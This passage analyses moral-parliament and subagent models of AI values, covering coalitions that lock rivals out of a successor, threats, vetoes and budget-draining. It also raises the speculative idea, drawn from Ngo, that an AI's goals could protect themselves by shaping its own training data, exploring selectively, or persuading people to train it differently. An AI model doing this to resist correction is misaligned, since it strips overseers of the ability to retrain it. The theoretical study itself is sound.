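A standing alliance is harder to prevent because it depends on how the modules vote, not on who owns the seats. B and C may not need to remember their agreement, since they may reach the same deal in every session if their rankings and shares stay the same. Resetting the shares ends their majority only if the agent's combined credence in their two theories falls to 50% or less.

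## Shutting rival modules out

If an agent can build its own replacement, a majority of its modules can avoid even the risk that the agent will lose confidence in the majority's theories. Suppose an AI whose values vote is about to build a more powerful successor, and someone proposes a successor with only some of the current values. The modules included in the proposal will all vote for it and the rest against it, and the included modules may have a majority. One participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reported that two MIRIx workshops in Boston, part of a series supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked on this problem without solving it.

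The workshops looked for a voting system that would reliably prevent this, but nothing they tried worked. They also considered a special rule for building successors, but expected it to be hard to define "successor" without loopholes. An agent could get much the same result by editing itself, by training a helper and gradually giving it more to do, or by handing its money to an organisation with a fixed charter.

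Suppose the agent with the 45/35/20 parliament has 100 units to spend each period and divides them among its modules in proportion to their seats. Suppose also that a successor would do the same among the modules it keeps.

| Successor contains | Votes in favour | A directs | B directs | C directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| A and C | 65 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| B and C | 55 | 0 | 64 | 36 |

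Any of these successors would pass a vote. B and C each do best with the other as partner, so A, the largest module, is most at risk of being shut out. A could offer B better terms, C could then outbid A, and so on. The bidding ends only when the agent builds one of the successors, so whichever pair is ahead has a reason to get its successor built quickly.

### When expelling a rival is too dangerous

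The table assumes that the successor keeps to the agreed division. If it instead decides by majority vote, as the old parliament did, and A and B expel C, A will have 45 of the remaining 80 seats. That is enough to win every vote, including a vote to build another successor without B. B should therefore refuse to help expel C, even though it would seem to gain 9 units per period. C should refuse to help B expel A, because B would then have 35 of the remaining 55 seats. It should also refuse to help A expel B, because A would then have a majority. All three modules therefore stay, even though no rule forbids expulsion.

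In their 2008 paper *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a theory on this logic for groups such as juntas, where no court enforces promises. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. A group is stable if no subgroup that could expel the others would itself be stable. When members have unequal power, a group of two is never stable, because the stronger can expel the weaker. A group of three is stable unless one member has more than half of the power. Otherwise it takes two members to expel the third, and the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger could then expel them.

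Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are therefore stable. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three hold 12 of the total 22 and can expel it safely, because they are stable without it. The newcomer can't avoid expulsion by finding partners, because it would have more than half of the power in any smaller group it joined. Even with the members that have 4 and 5, it would have 10 out of 19.

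The same thing could happen to A. Its 45 seats are safe when B and C hold the other 55, but not if those 55 belong to three modules with 23, 18 and 14 seats. When modules have nearly but not exactly equal power, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so seven such modules would stay together, while five or six would shrink to three.

Applying this theory to value modules is a conjecture, which assumes that they can look several steps ahead and that nothing can bind them to a promise. The second assumption may well fail for a successor, because its builder can fix the weights in its design. If the successor must always give 56 units to A and 44 to B, B has nothing to fear from A and so no longer has a reason to protect C, and the expulsion passes by 80 votes to 20. Reliable promises also make most of the useful trades between modules possible.

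B might be unsure whether the weights will hold. If it would get about 44 units if they hold and nothing otherwise, it expects to gain from the expulsion only if it is more than 80% confident that they will hold. If B is confident but wrong, A gains lasting control. If the weights do hold, no single module controls the successor, but A and B have permanently excluded C. Later evidence for C's theory would make no difference, because the successor has no seat for C.

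### How far a voting lottery helps

The LessWrong participant who compared an irreversible alliance to such a successor thought the two differ only in how they interact with the parliament's voting lottery.

Suppose the agent really holds the lottery. If A and B vote as a bloc on ten separate decisions, C has a 20% chance of winning each one, so it wins two on average and has about an 89% chance of winning at least one. If a single draw instead chooses between a successor run by A and B and a successor run by C, C still wins two of the ten decisions on average, but its chance of winning any is only 20%. The single draw is therefore much worse for C if winning one decision would get it most of what it values.

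A real lottery protects small modules when decisions come up repeatedly, but it also gives each of them a chance to win a decision that can't be reversed. Under majority rule, a proposal to build a successor that serves only C would lose by 80 votes to 20. Under the lottery, it has a 20% chance of passing each time, and if C can propose it in every session, the chance that it passes at least once in ten sessions is 89%.

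Under Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery, C's proposal would always fail. But this version doesn't protect C either, because a proposal by A and B to exclude C would always pass.

The same LessWrong participant thought the lottery might help in another way. Before the modules know which successors will be proposed and in what order, each may gain from an agreement never to vote for a successor that excludes any of them. But a module that expects to get the first chance to lock the others out might not agree to this.

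For example, suppose each module in turn proposes a successor that serves only itself, and each proposal passes with a probability equal to the proposer's share of the seats. If all three fail, the modules go back to ordinary bargaining, from which A expects 60% of the most it could get. If A goes first, its expected score without a ban is

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.62

This is better than the 0.60 it would get with a ban, so A won't sign. Without a ban, A expects only 0.41 if it goes last and 0.51 if the order is random. So A would sign before learning the order, but would refuse afterwards if it was first. If ordinary bargaining were worth 80% to A instead of 60%, A would sign even if it was first, because it would expect only 0.68 without a ban.

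Requiring every module's consent for a successor would protect C too, though any module could then block a successor that the agent badly needed.

### Who makes the proposals

A module can also exclude its rivals from the benefits of a decision while they keep all their seats. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had not defined how the parliament sets its agenda. Participants noted that if votes happen one after another, modules will bargain over the order. Research on legislatures suggests that the right to make proposals can matter even more, particularly when the last decision stands until members agree on a new one.

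*A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis, 2004) studies three legislators who divide a new dollar in every period. One legislator, drawn at random, proposes a division, and it passes with two votes. If it fails, the legislators divide the dollar as they did in the previous period. Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which each period's proposer eventually takes the whole dollar, however patient the legislators are and however they divided the first dollar.

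An earlier version, *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001), shows how this happens. Suppose modules A, B and C play this game with 100 units and last divided them 70/30/0. If A or B makes the next proposal, it can claim all 100 units with C's support. C gets nothing this period whether or not it agrees, but agreeing lets it claim more when its own turn to propose comes. If the 70/30/0 division were still the default, C would have to give B 30 units for its vote. Once one module has everything, C can claim all 100 units with the support of the other module that has nothing.

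If C makes the next proposal instead, it can give B the same 30 units as before, keep 70 and leave A with nothing. So in each period, one module has a two-in-three chance of taking everything. This takes at most two and a half periods on average, whatever the starting division, and from then on whoever proposes takes all 100 units.

No module has lasting control in this game, because the right to propose keeps passing from one module to another. Each module takes everything about a third of the time. In the 45/35/20 parliament, C would take everything as often as A if each module were equally likely to propose.

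The outcome is different if one member has a veto. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, analysed the same game but required one particular member to agree to every proposal. A module with exactly 50 of a parliament's 100 seats has such a veto. Nunnari proved that there is always an equilibrium in which the member with the veto eventually gets almost all the money, and that if the members are impatient enough, the only stable outcome is for that member to have all of it.

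The process is gradual. Each time the veto holder takes more, it needs a vote from another member, who demands a short-term gain in return because it will have less bargaining power afterwards. Patient members demand more, which slows the process. The veto holder may even accept a smaller amount for a while if the change also reduces what another member gets by default, because that member will then accept less in return for its vote.

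Giving the veto holder fewer chances to propose delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. Nunnari found that letting only the other members propose does prevent it, because the veto holder then can't get more than its initial amount. The result is less clear when one member always proposes. Nunnari cites a model by Diermeier and Fong in which the other members protect each other from a permanent proposer, but also constructs an equilibrium in which the proposer takes everything.

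Nunnari's laboratory experiments with human committees supported the main predictions. The amount going to the veto holder grew over time, and faster in less patient committees. Most divisions gave money only to the veto holder and one other member. Sethi and Verriest's *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* offers a model that they say fits the existing data better. In their model, members without a veto can cooperate to limit the veto holder's power. The veto holder can sometimes gain by giving them more influence over proposals, because this can break up their cooperation.

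A member without a veto may also keep control of the agenda by rewarding supporters. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) compared two kinds of laboratory committee. In one, a random draw picked a new proposer for each round of bargaining. In the other, a successful proposer kept the role for as long as a majority supported them. The standard theory, which assumes that members ignore past behaviour, predicts the same outcomes in both.

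But when proposers could keep the role, more than 90% of the first ones held on to it for long stretches. They often gave money to the same partners each time, and the members they left out received nothing and tended to stay excluded. Some committees were more generous. Their outcomes fell into four groups:

| Who received money | Equal amounts | Unequal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Only a bare majority | 31% | 26% |
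| Every member | 27% | 16% |

Participants kept these coalitions together by rewarding and punishing each other for past behaviour. Modules with no memory between sessions couldn't do this. However, the equilibria that Kalandrakis and Nunnari describe require only a record of the last decision. An agent that starts each new budget from the previous one already has that record.

### Threats between modules

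A module that can't win a vote might still get its way by threatening to adopt a policy its rivals would hate. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that the parliament's delegates don't blackmail each other, but he hadn't fully specified what this would rule out. In the LessWrong discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also saw threats as a major problem.

The donor who gives 60 units to deworming and 40 to soup kitchens shows what such a threat could achieve. Suppose each module owns its share of the money, and they agree to whatever the unweighted Nash solution recommends. Without threats, the modules have nothing to trade, so the division stays at 60–40. Now suppose that each unit spent on a certain harmful project cancels the benefit of two units of deworming, and the kitchen module commits to spending all its money on this project unless the two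 modules reach a deal.

If they fail to agree, the deworming module's score will be 60 − 80 = −20, and the kitchen module's will be 0. When x is the number of units that go to deworming, the Nash solution maximises

(x + 20) × (100 − x)

The answer is x = 40, so the threat raises the kitchens' funding from 40 units to 60, and nobody funds the harmful project. If each unit spent on the project cancelled four units of deworming, the kitchens would get all 100 units.

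The deworming module could make the same kind of threat against soup kitchens. The table shows the results when each unit of harmful spending cancels two units of the rival's benefit.

| Who makes a threat | Deworming gets | Kitchens get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Kitchen module only | 40 | 60 |
| Deworming module only | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 70 | 30 |

Each module does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the larger module gains because it can do more damage. A single threat affects only the current decision, but a module could use a threat to demand permanent seats.

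These threats work only if a module can choose what happens when bargaining fails, and if its rival believes it will carry out the threat. The kitchen module would lose 40 units of its own by carrying out its threat. If the designer fixes the disagreement point in advance, for example as a lottery over the theories' favourite options, a module can't choose what happens when bargaining fails.

The voting rule also affects how much a module can gain by making threats. Suppose C threatens to cast its 20 votes for an option that A and B both consider disastrous. Under majority rule, A and B can ignore the threat because their 80 votes will defeat the option. Under a real lottery, the option would have a 20% chance of winning, so they might concede a great deal to change C's mind. Under Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery, they would believe the option had that 20% chance and might concede just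 as much, even though it would never win with 20 votes against 80.

Another participant thought threats were only one example of what might go wrong if the delegates were truly intelligent. In a superintelligent AI, they might invent many unexpected tactics, and there is little reason to think these would bring the parliament's decisions closer to the right answer. The participant suggested giving delegates a fixed procedure for accepting deals, or replacing them with an algorithm inspired by a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model already takes the second approach, since the agent calculates the Nash solution. An agent whose modules are trained to pursue their own objectives may lack this protection. If each module has a limited budget of votes, for instance, one might learn to make a rival waste its votes.

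A rule against threats would also have to separate them from ordinary hard bargaining. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount. A module that did this might pressure the others without promising to harm anyone. In the 45/35/20 parliament, A and B could leave out C if it demanded too much. If every decision needed all three modules' consent, A and B would have to meet C's demand or persuade it to back down.

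### Steering what the agent learns

When seats depend on credence, a module can gain seats by changing what the agent believes about morality. One participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned that delegates might want to insure each other against losing influence as the agent learned from the results of its decisions. No work on moral parliaments seems to model a module that deliberately steers this learning. Economists study a related problem, Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses what another will find out, but applying it to value modules is an inference.

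An agent that updates its credences correctly can't expect a test to raise its credence in a theory on average, because if it expected that, it should already have raised the credence. But a module may care less about its average number of seats than about its chance of reaching a majority.

Suppose A has 45 seats because the agent has a credence of 0.45 in its theory, and A can choose which moral question the agent investigates next. One possible investigation always favours A's theory if the theory is true, and also favours it 79% of the time if it is false. A favourable result would raise the agent's credence to 0.51, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0. The probability of a favourable result is

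0.45 / 0.51 ≈ 0.88

A therefore has an 88% chance of gaining a majority, even though the agent's average credence in A's theory stays at 0.45. An infallible test would give A a majority only 45% of the time. Once A had 51 seats, it could vote to end all further investigation and make its majority permanent.

Even without a test that has exactly these properties, A could let the agent consider many small pieces of evidence and stop the inquiry as soon as A's credence reached 0.51. If each piece changes the credence only slightly and the inquiry would otherwise continue until the truth was clear, the chance of success is again about 88%. By the same method, C could get from 0.20 to 0.51 about 39% of the time.

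These figures are for an agent that understands how A chose the evidence. If A can hide unfavourable results, it can also raise the agent's average credence in A's theory. For example, suppose the agent sees three arguments for A's theory, each of which it considers 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. Its credence rises from 0.45 to about 0.73. If A has held back three equally strong arguments against the theory, the agent's credence should have stayed at 0.45.

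To steer the agent's learning, A needs control over what the agent investigates. If the parliament decides this by majority vote, A needs a partner. B has a reason to vote against an investigation that could disprove C's theory, even though both A and B would gain seats if it did. If the agent ruled out C's theory and learned nothing about the other two, its credences in A's and B's theories would become 0.56 and 0.44, the same proportions as in a successor without C, and A would have a majority. B has this reason even if C's theory is false and the agent could easily find that out.

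## Vetoes and self-strengthening in subagent models

A subagent can't be expelled or outvoted if every change needs its consent. The subagents in John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) have this protection, and they refuse to swap one pizza topping for another. The example has four pizzas and two subagents, one that cares only about pepperoni and one that cares only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni module's score | Mushroom module's score |
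|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The agent will swap plain cheese for any of the other three pizzas, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But one module or the other vetoes any swap between pepperoni and mushroom, so the agent keeps whichever it had first. The agent isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would accept a swap in either direction.

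Economists often defend utility functions by showing that an agent without one can lose money by trading in circles. This agent has no utility function over toppings, but it avoids that loss as long as both modules dislike losing money. Every swap they accept leaves both scores at least as high as before, so no series of swaps can return the agent to its first pizza with less money.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. The result is about behaviour and doesn't show that the agent has separate parts, since a program with the single rule "never give up a topping" would choose the same pizzas.

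### What a veto preserves

Suppose the donor's deworming and soup-kitchen modules each have a veto over changes to how she divides 100 units a year. The current division wastes 10 units, which the modules agree to split equally. The table shows two possible starting points.

| Starting division (deworming/kitchens) | Division after the agreement |
|---|---|
| 80/10 | 85/15 |
| 10/80 | 15/85 |

After the agreement, any change would take units from one module, and that module would veto it. The modules' rankings and the donor's credences are the same in both cases, but the deworming module directs 85 units in one and 15 in the other. If she later becomes nearly certain that the soup-kitchen theory is true, the 85/15 division will still stand, unless the rules let new evidence move money without a vote.

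The deworming module's 85 units give it close to lasting control, but it hasn't taken over, because it started with most of those units. Its rival's veto also stops it from getting the other 15. By contrast, a single veto holder in a legislature that decides by majority can eventually gain almost everything.

The committee is vulnerable to anything that changes the division without a vote. Suppose a clerical error moves 10 units from the kitchens to deworming. A vote on that change would have needed both modules' approval. Reversing it also needs both, and the deworming module will refuse. If that module can cause such errors, or can draft the budget that applies when nobody objects in time, it can build up control in small steps and use its veto to protect each gain.

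Wentworth's main real-world example is a market, whose traders never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth. Nate Soares gives a numerical example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which is based on conversations with Wentworth. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. The market price is three peppers for a mushroom, and someone offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does, so an outsider who knew only the price couldn't predict whether it would accept.

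### Contracts made before the offers arrive

Soares objects that capable traders wouldn't miss out on easy gains because of their vetoes. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and Bob would be no worse off. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off.

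Modules that can't compensate each other may still gain by agreeing before they know which offer will come. Suppose the donor's modules will get one of two equally likely offers. Either deworming gains 10 units and the kitchens lose 1, or the kitchens gain 10 and deworming loses 1. A committee with vetoes refuses both. If the modules commit in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, each module's expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units.

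Wentworth came to accept this kind of argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that a committee should make such contracts in advance, and that it will then act as if it had a single utility function. If an agent trades off its modules' interests at different rates in different offers, it could do better for one module without doing worse for another. Suppose it would accept an offer that takes 2 units from deworming and gives the kitchens 1, but refuse an equally likely offer that takes only 1 unit from deworming for the same gain. Reversing both answers would halve deworming's expected loss without reducing the kitchens' expected gain. The agent can rule out all such waste only by using one rate for every offer, which amounts to using the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

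The modules must be able to bind themselves, because whichever one loses from an offer will want to veto it. They also need a reasonable idea of which offers to expect. In the example, the kitchen module gains from the contract on average if more than one offer in eleven favours it. Suppose the modules sign a contract for a long series of offers, expecting half to favour each side, but only one in twenty favours the kitchen module. That module then loses 0.45 units per offer on average, while the deworming module gains 9.45. The deworming module gets its way nineteen times in twenty, and the kitchen module can no longer refuse. Both modules had good reason to sign the contract, but it has given the deworming module something close to lasting control, which their vetoes would have prevented.

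Contracting doesn't necessarily remove a starting advantage either. Suppose the modules have logarithmic utility and start from the 85/15 division. Neither will accept a contract that leaves it worse off, so their weights must be 0.85 and 0.15.

### Must a committee make these contracts?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion depends on assuming that the agent looks only one step ahead and gives up its default only for something it strictly prefers. An agent that plans further ahead can avoid waste and still have gaps in its preferences.

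For example, suppose an agent prefers mushroom pizza with extra cheese to ordinary mushroom pizza, but has no preference between either of them and pepperoni. It can take the ordinary mushroom pizza now, or wait and then choose between the other two. If it looks only one step ahead, it might take the ordinary mushroom. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available plan, so it waits and can then choose either of the other two. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen, even if it is uncertain about what will happen.

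Wentworth replied that once such an agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that later choices can still reveal the gap in its preferences. An agent indifferent between pepperoni and the better mushroom pizza would always choose pepperoni with extra cheese over that mushroom pizza, while an agent with a gap between them might choose either.

Petersen's proof shows that a single agent can have gaps in its ranking without being wasteful, but it doesn't show that separate subagents would turn down a profitable contract. Petersen notes that building an agent out of several subagents is different, and sees possible collusion between them as a major obstacle to creating stable gaps this way.

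A related dispute concerns gambles. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains a pepperoni pizza and which contains a mushroom pizza, and someone adds a dollar to the second box. The second box offers the same chance of each pizza, plus a dollar. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, assuming that a dollar isn't enough to create one. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that in such cases it is irrational not to prefer the gamble with the better chances. If they are right, a committee that is equally likely to start with either pizza should agree in advance to swap it for the other pizza plus a dollar. But their principle doesn't cover offers that aren't balanced in this way, so it can't determine a full set of weights by itself.

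In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth points out that many real systems never make such deals. For example, the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading energy because of an argument that they should. Modules as simple as those in the pizza example may likewise keep their vetoes and starting advantages indefinitely. The case for contracting is much stronger for modules that can foresee offers and keep promises.

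### Bargains with a future self

A person's motives at different times can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by the way people value delayed rewards. In his account, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that, so a person can change her mind as a reward gets close.

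Suppose k is 1 and a woman can either drink one evening or stay sober. Drinking is worth 50 to her immediately, and staying sober brings a benefit worth 100 two days later. Ten days beforehand, drinking is worth about 4.5 to her and staying sober about 7.7, so she plans to stay sober. On the evening, drinking is worth 50 and staying sober about 33, so she drinks.

Ainslie describes willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future motives. If a drinker believes that her choice tonight will settle what she does every night for a week, she compares the totals for seven evenings, which are about 130 for drinking and 133 for staying sober. Her resolution has force because a lapse tonight would make her expect more lapses. The short-term motive can still prevail if she finds an exception, such as a birthday, that leaves the rule intact. Ainslie compares this bargain to a repeated prisoner's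 dilemma, in which each player cooperates only as long as the others seem likely to. The MATS research programme's page on Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, lists a recent project that also treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game.

Either short-term or long-term motives can gain too much control. Ainslie warns that people can become so afraid of setting a bad precedent that they follow their rules compulsively, even when an exception would do no harm. A reader commenting on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay written under Ngo's mentorship, gives a reason to expect the long-term motive to win. The morning after a party, a person's motive to be productive gives her a reason to weaken her motive to drink, perhaps permanently, and the motive to drink is too short-sighted to resist. The reader acknowledges that many people nevertheless keep partying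 for years, and suggests that the motive is hard to suppress, that advertising and friends keep reviving it, and that it can become part of a person's identity, which makes it less short-sighted.

Experiments support some of Ainslie's account. People and pigeons often prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far away, then switch to the smaller one when it is close. Some of Ainslie's pigeons learned to peck a key that only removed a later temptation. Researchers have found that people and rats are more willing to wait when one choice settles a whole series of rewards. But rats presumably don't make resolutions, and adding up the values of several delayed rewards is enough to produce the effect, as in the woman's seven evenings. These results therefore don't show that separate motives are bargaining.

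### Parts that control their own evidence

A motive can also prevail by keeping its rivals from being considered. Kaj Sotala's series of essays on subagents in the human mind draws on an idea from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, that after a painful experience, protective parts of the mind watch for anything similar and block actions or memories that might bring the pain back. Sotala uses this to explain why people often fail to change a habit they know is bad. Some parts favour the change, but others remain unconvinced, so the old behaviour continues.

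This is much like the pizza committee, although a mind doesn't have to give every part a veto. One reader suggested in a comment on *Why Subagents?* that some parts are strong enough to block a particular decision. If you ignore the parts that are too weak or don't care, the rest look like a committee that requires unanimous agreement.

When a part blocks an action, it also prevents the experience that could correct its prediction. Suppose four of a man's first five talks went badly, so a protective part expects 80% of his talks to go badly, although the true rate is 10%. If he gave 20 more talks, about two would go badly, making six out of 25, and the estimate would fall to 24%. But if the part makes him refuse every invitation, the estimate stays at 80%. He may also feel relieved each time he refuses, which could strengthen the habit.

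Small early differences can become permanent in this way even if neither motive is more rewarding than the other. Suppose two motives each start with a strength of 1. The chance that a motive decides the next action equals its share of the total strength, and each time it decides, its strength grows by 1. Whichever acts first then has a two-in-three chance of acting next. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, each motive's share of the decisions eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up making more than 90% of the decisions. If the chances are instead proportional to the square of each motive's strength, one motive is certain to make every decision from some point on. Real motives may follow neither rule, but the model shows that a motive can become dominant without being better than its rivals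 or winning a bargain with them.

A value can lose a bargain without being suppressed. In *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and his family serves him chicken for Christmas dinner. If he eats it, he may feel guilty and donate to an animal charity to make up for it, so his vegan preference still affects what he does even though it lost. He might instead refuse the chicken and decide that his family are disappointing anyway, which weakens the losing preference, his wish to be a good family member.

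One way to tell bargaining from suppression is to ask what would have happened if the losing motive had been much stronger. In a bargain, a stronger objection would have led to better terms or no deal. If another part keeps the motive from being considered, making it stronger changes nothing. A suppressed motive may never regain influence if it can grow only through experiences that the dominant part prevents.

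Evidence for protective parts comes mainly from therapists' reports and from what people notice in their own minds. Patients may describe their feelings as parts because their therapists do, and a therapy can help people even if its theory of the mind is wrong. Behaviour can't show whether the parts exist either, since an ordinary fear of giving talks would also keep the man from finding out that most talks go well. Wentworth imagined a more direct test, in which an AI would search a complete map of a brain's connections for separate optimisers that negotiate with each other. He expected it to find several, but the test was well beyond the technology of the time.

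### Early goals in a coalition

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) applies similar ideas to AI systems whose goals change as they learn. Ngo treats each goal as a subagent that bargains over how the agent will develop. The goals also bargain with a general pressure to make them simpler and more systematic. The result depends heavily on the starting conditions. Even an unsophisticated goal could keep considerable influence over a much more intelligent agent because it secured that influence early, as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what Ngo does. One simple goal takes over completely only if the pressure to systematise has unlimited bargaining power.

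Goals could also affect how training changes the system. An AI might choose or create some of its own training data, explore in ways that keep it from learning certain things, or persuade people to train it differently. A goal that influenced these choices could protect itself much as the man's fear of giving talks does. Ngo calls all of this speculative, and considers it less plausible for low-level subagents, which may not understand their situation well enough to do this.

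An early goal's influence lasts only if later versions of the agent honour the agreements that protect it. Those versions may have strong reasons to break the agreements, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken. Ngo suggests that an agent might keep its past self's commitments because breaking them would give its future selves a reason to break the commitments it makes now. This resembles Ainslie's explanation of resolutions and has the same weakness, since a later self can always decide that a particular promise is an exception.

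People outside the agent can also affect the bargaining. Ngo suggests that a subagent with goals humans share might gain influence because it could easily warn humans about the other subagents, even if it never does. Its influence would then depend on whether humans would listen, as well as on the shares it started with.

Ngo has since considered whether one subagent might take over a coalition. The subagents could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo therefore favours procedures that it is in each subagent's interest to follow, such as letting one divide a cake and the other choose a piece. Countries often become dictatorships, but Ngo argues that dictatorships tend to fall behind other countries, and expects something similar for agents. This argument relies on competition between agents. If an agent has no serious competitors,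 a subagent that takes it over could stay in control even if the agent becomes less capable as a result.

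## Learning systems whose objectives compete

Results about voters and legislators may not hold for value modules. In a learning system, researchers can choose the modules' objectives and observe which module controls the agent. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, where the moral theories' votes determine how a single agent moves around a small grid.

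### How Nash voting works

The agent plays through many episodes, each a short run of the task. Every theory starts an episode with the same budget of votes. At each time step:

1. Each theory votes for or against every available action. A vote can be of any size.
2. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.
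3. Each theory pays for its votes. In the main experiments, a vote of 3 for one action and a vote of 2 against another cost 5 in total.
4. If a theory tries to spend more than it has, the agent scales its votes down to fit. The theory then has no votes left until the next episode.

Every theory gets the same budget, and the agent's credence in a theory sets the weight of its votes. This matters if votes have a quadratic cost, so that spending a budget of b on a single vote gives it a size of √b. Suppose budgets instead matched credence, with 0.4 for deontology, which judges actions by rules, and 0.6 for utilitarianism. Utilitarianism would win by about 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer then split deontology into two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, their votes would add up to about 0.89, and deontology would win even though the agent's beliefs hadn't changed. With equal budgets and weighted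 votes, splitting a theory doesn't affect the result as long as its variants vote the same way.

Each theory's voter is a separate neural network that receives the state of the grid, the credences and its own remaining budget. The networks train against each other, each to raise its own theory's total score over the episode. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own votes. Unlike the Nash bargaining solution, such an equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal.

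### What happened on the trolley tracks

In the simplest grid, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can redirect it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory scores doing nothing as −X and redirecting the trolley as −1. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores them 0 and −1.

The theory with the higher credence always won, whatever the value of X. The episode contained only one decision, so saving votes had no benefit and both theories spent all of theirs. A utilitarian theory therefore lost at a credence of 0.49 even when ten lives were at stake, and won at 0.51 even when one track had barely more lives on it than the other.

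A second grid added a compromise. The theories scored its three outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the tracks | −1 | −4 |
| Redirect the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Redirecting the trolley is a reasonable compromise if X is large and the credences are close, but the agent almost never did it. With two theories and one decision, a small lead in credence is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose the credences are 0.55 and 0.45 and each theory has a budget of 1. If the utilitarian theory spends its whole budget on pushing, that action gets 0.55. The deontological theory has 0.45 to spend after weighting. Each unit it spends closes the gap by the same amount, whether it votes against pushing or for redirecting, so pushing still wins by 0.10.

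The agent sometimes compromised when the voting networks had less information about each other. In this version, Ecoffet and Lehman trained each network to represent any of three theories, without information about which one its opponent represented. The third was an artificial theory that ranked redirecting the trolley as the worst option. When the utilitarian and deontological theories faced each other, the agent occasionally redirected the trolley.

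The stakes began to matter when the agent faced two simple trolley problems in one episode, with a single vote budget for both and a new random X in the second. If few lives were at stake in the first problem, the utilitarian theory could do better by saving votes for the second, as members of committees with storable votes do.

These results are only rough evidence. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and several versions of Nash voting never stabilized. For those, they reported the stage of training that seemed closest to an equilibrium. When they put two of the three-option problems in one episode, training was so unstable that they couldn't tell whether an equilibrium existed.

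### Draining a rival's budget

Ecoffet and Lehman warn that a theory might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes, but they didn't test this. The following two-step example, which is not theirs, shows how this could work.

Suppose modules A and B have credences of 0.4 and 0.6, and 100 votes each. If the episode contains one decision, B wins it, because its weighted votes are worth up to 60 and A's up to 40. Now suppose A can first steer the agent into a situation where one action would be a disaster for B and a small gain for A. The modules vote at the same time, and neither can see the other's budget. The table shows weighted votes, with B's first.

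| B's votes in step 1 | A's votes in step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 42 to 0, B wins | 18 to 40, A wins |
| 70 | 50 | 42 to 20, B wins | 18 to 20, A wins |
| 30 | 50 | 18 to 20, A wins | 42 to 20, B wins |
| 30 | 0 | 18 to 0, B wins | 42 to 40, B wins |

B needs 67 votes to be certain of winning a decision, so it can't be certain of winning both. If it uses 70 votes to protect itself from the disaster, it may lose the second decision, which it would have won if the first had never come up. Splitting its votes evenly isn't safe either, because A could put 76 votes on one of them.

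The trap is weaker if A gains nothing from the disaster. B might then cast only 30 votes, guessing that A won't spend any on the disaster, and win both decisions. The trap also depends on the votes being secret. If B could see A's votes before casting its own, it could cancel every three of them with two and keep its weighted lead of 20.

A may also have to use up votes to create the situation, because the modules vote on each of the agent's moves and A has to win the vote that leads into the trap. B can oppose that move, but if B doesn't know how many votes A will cast, opposing it uses up B's budget in the same way.

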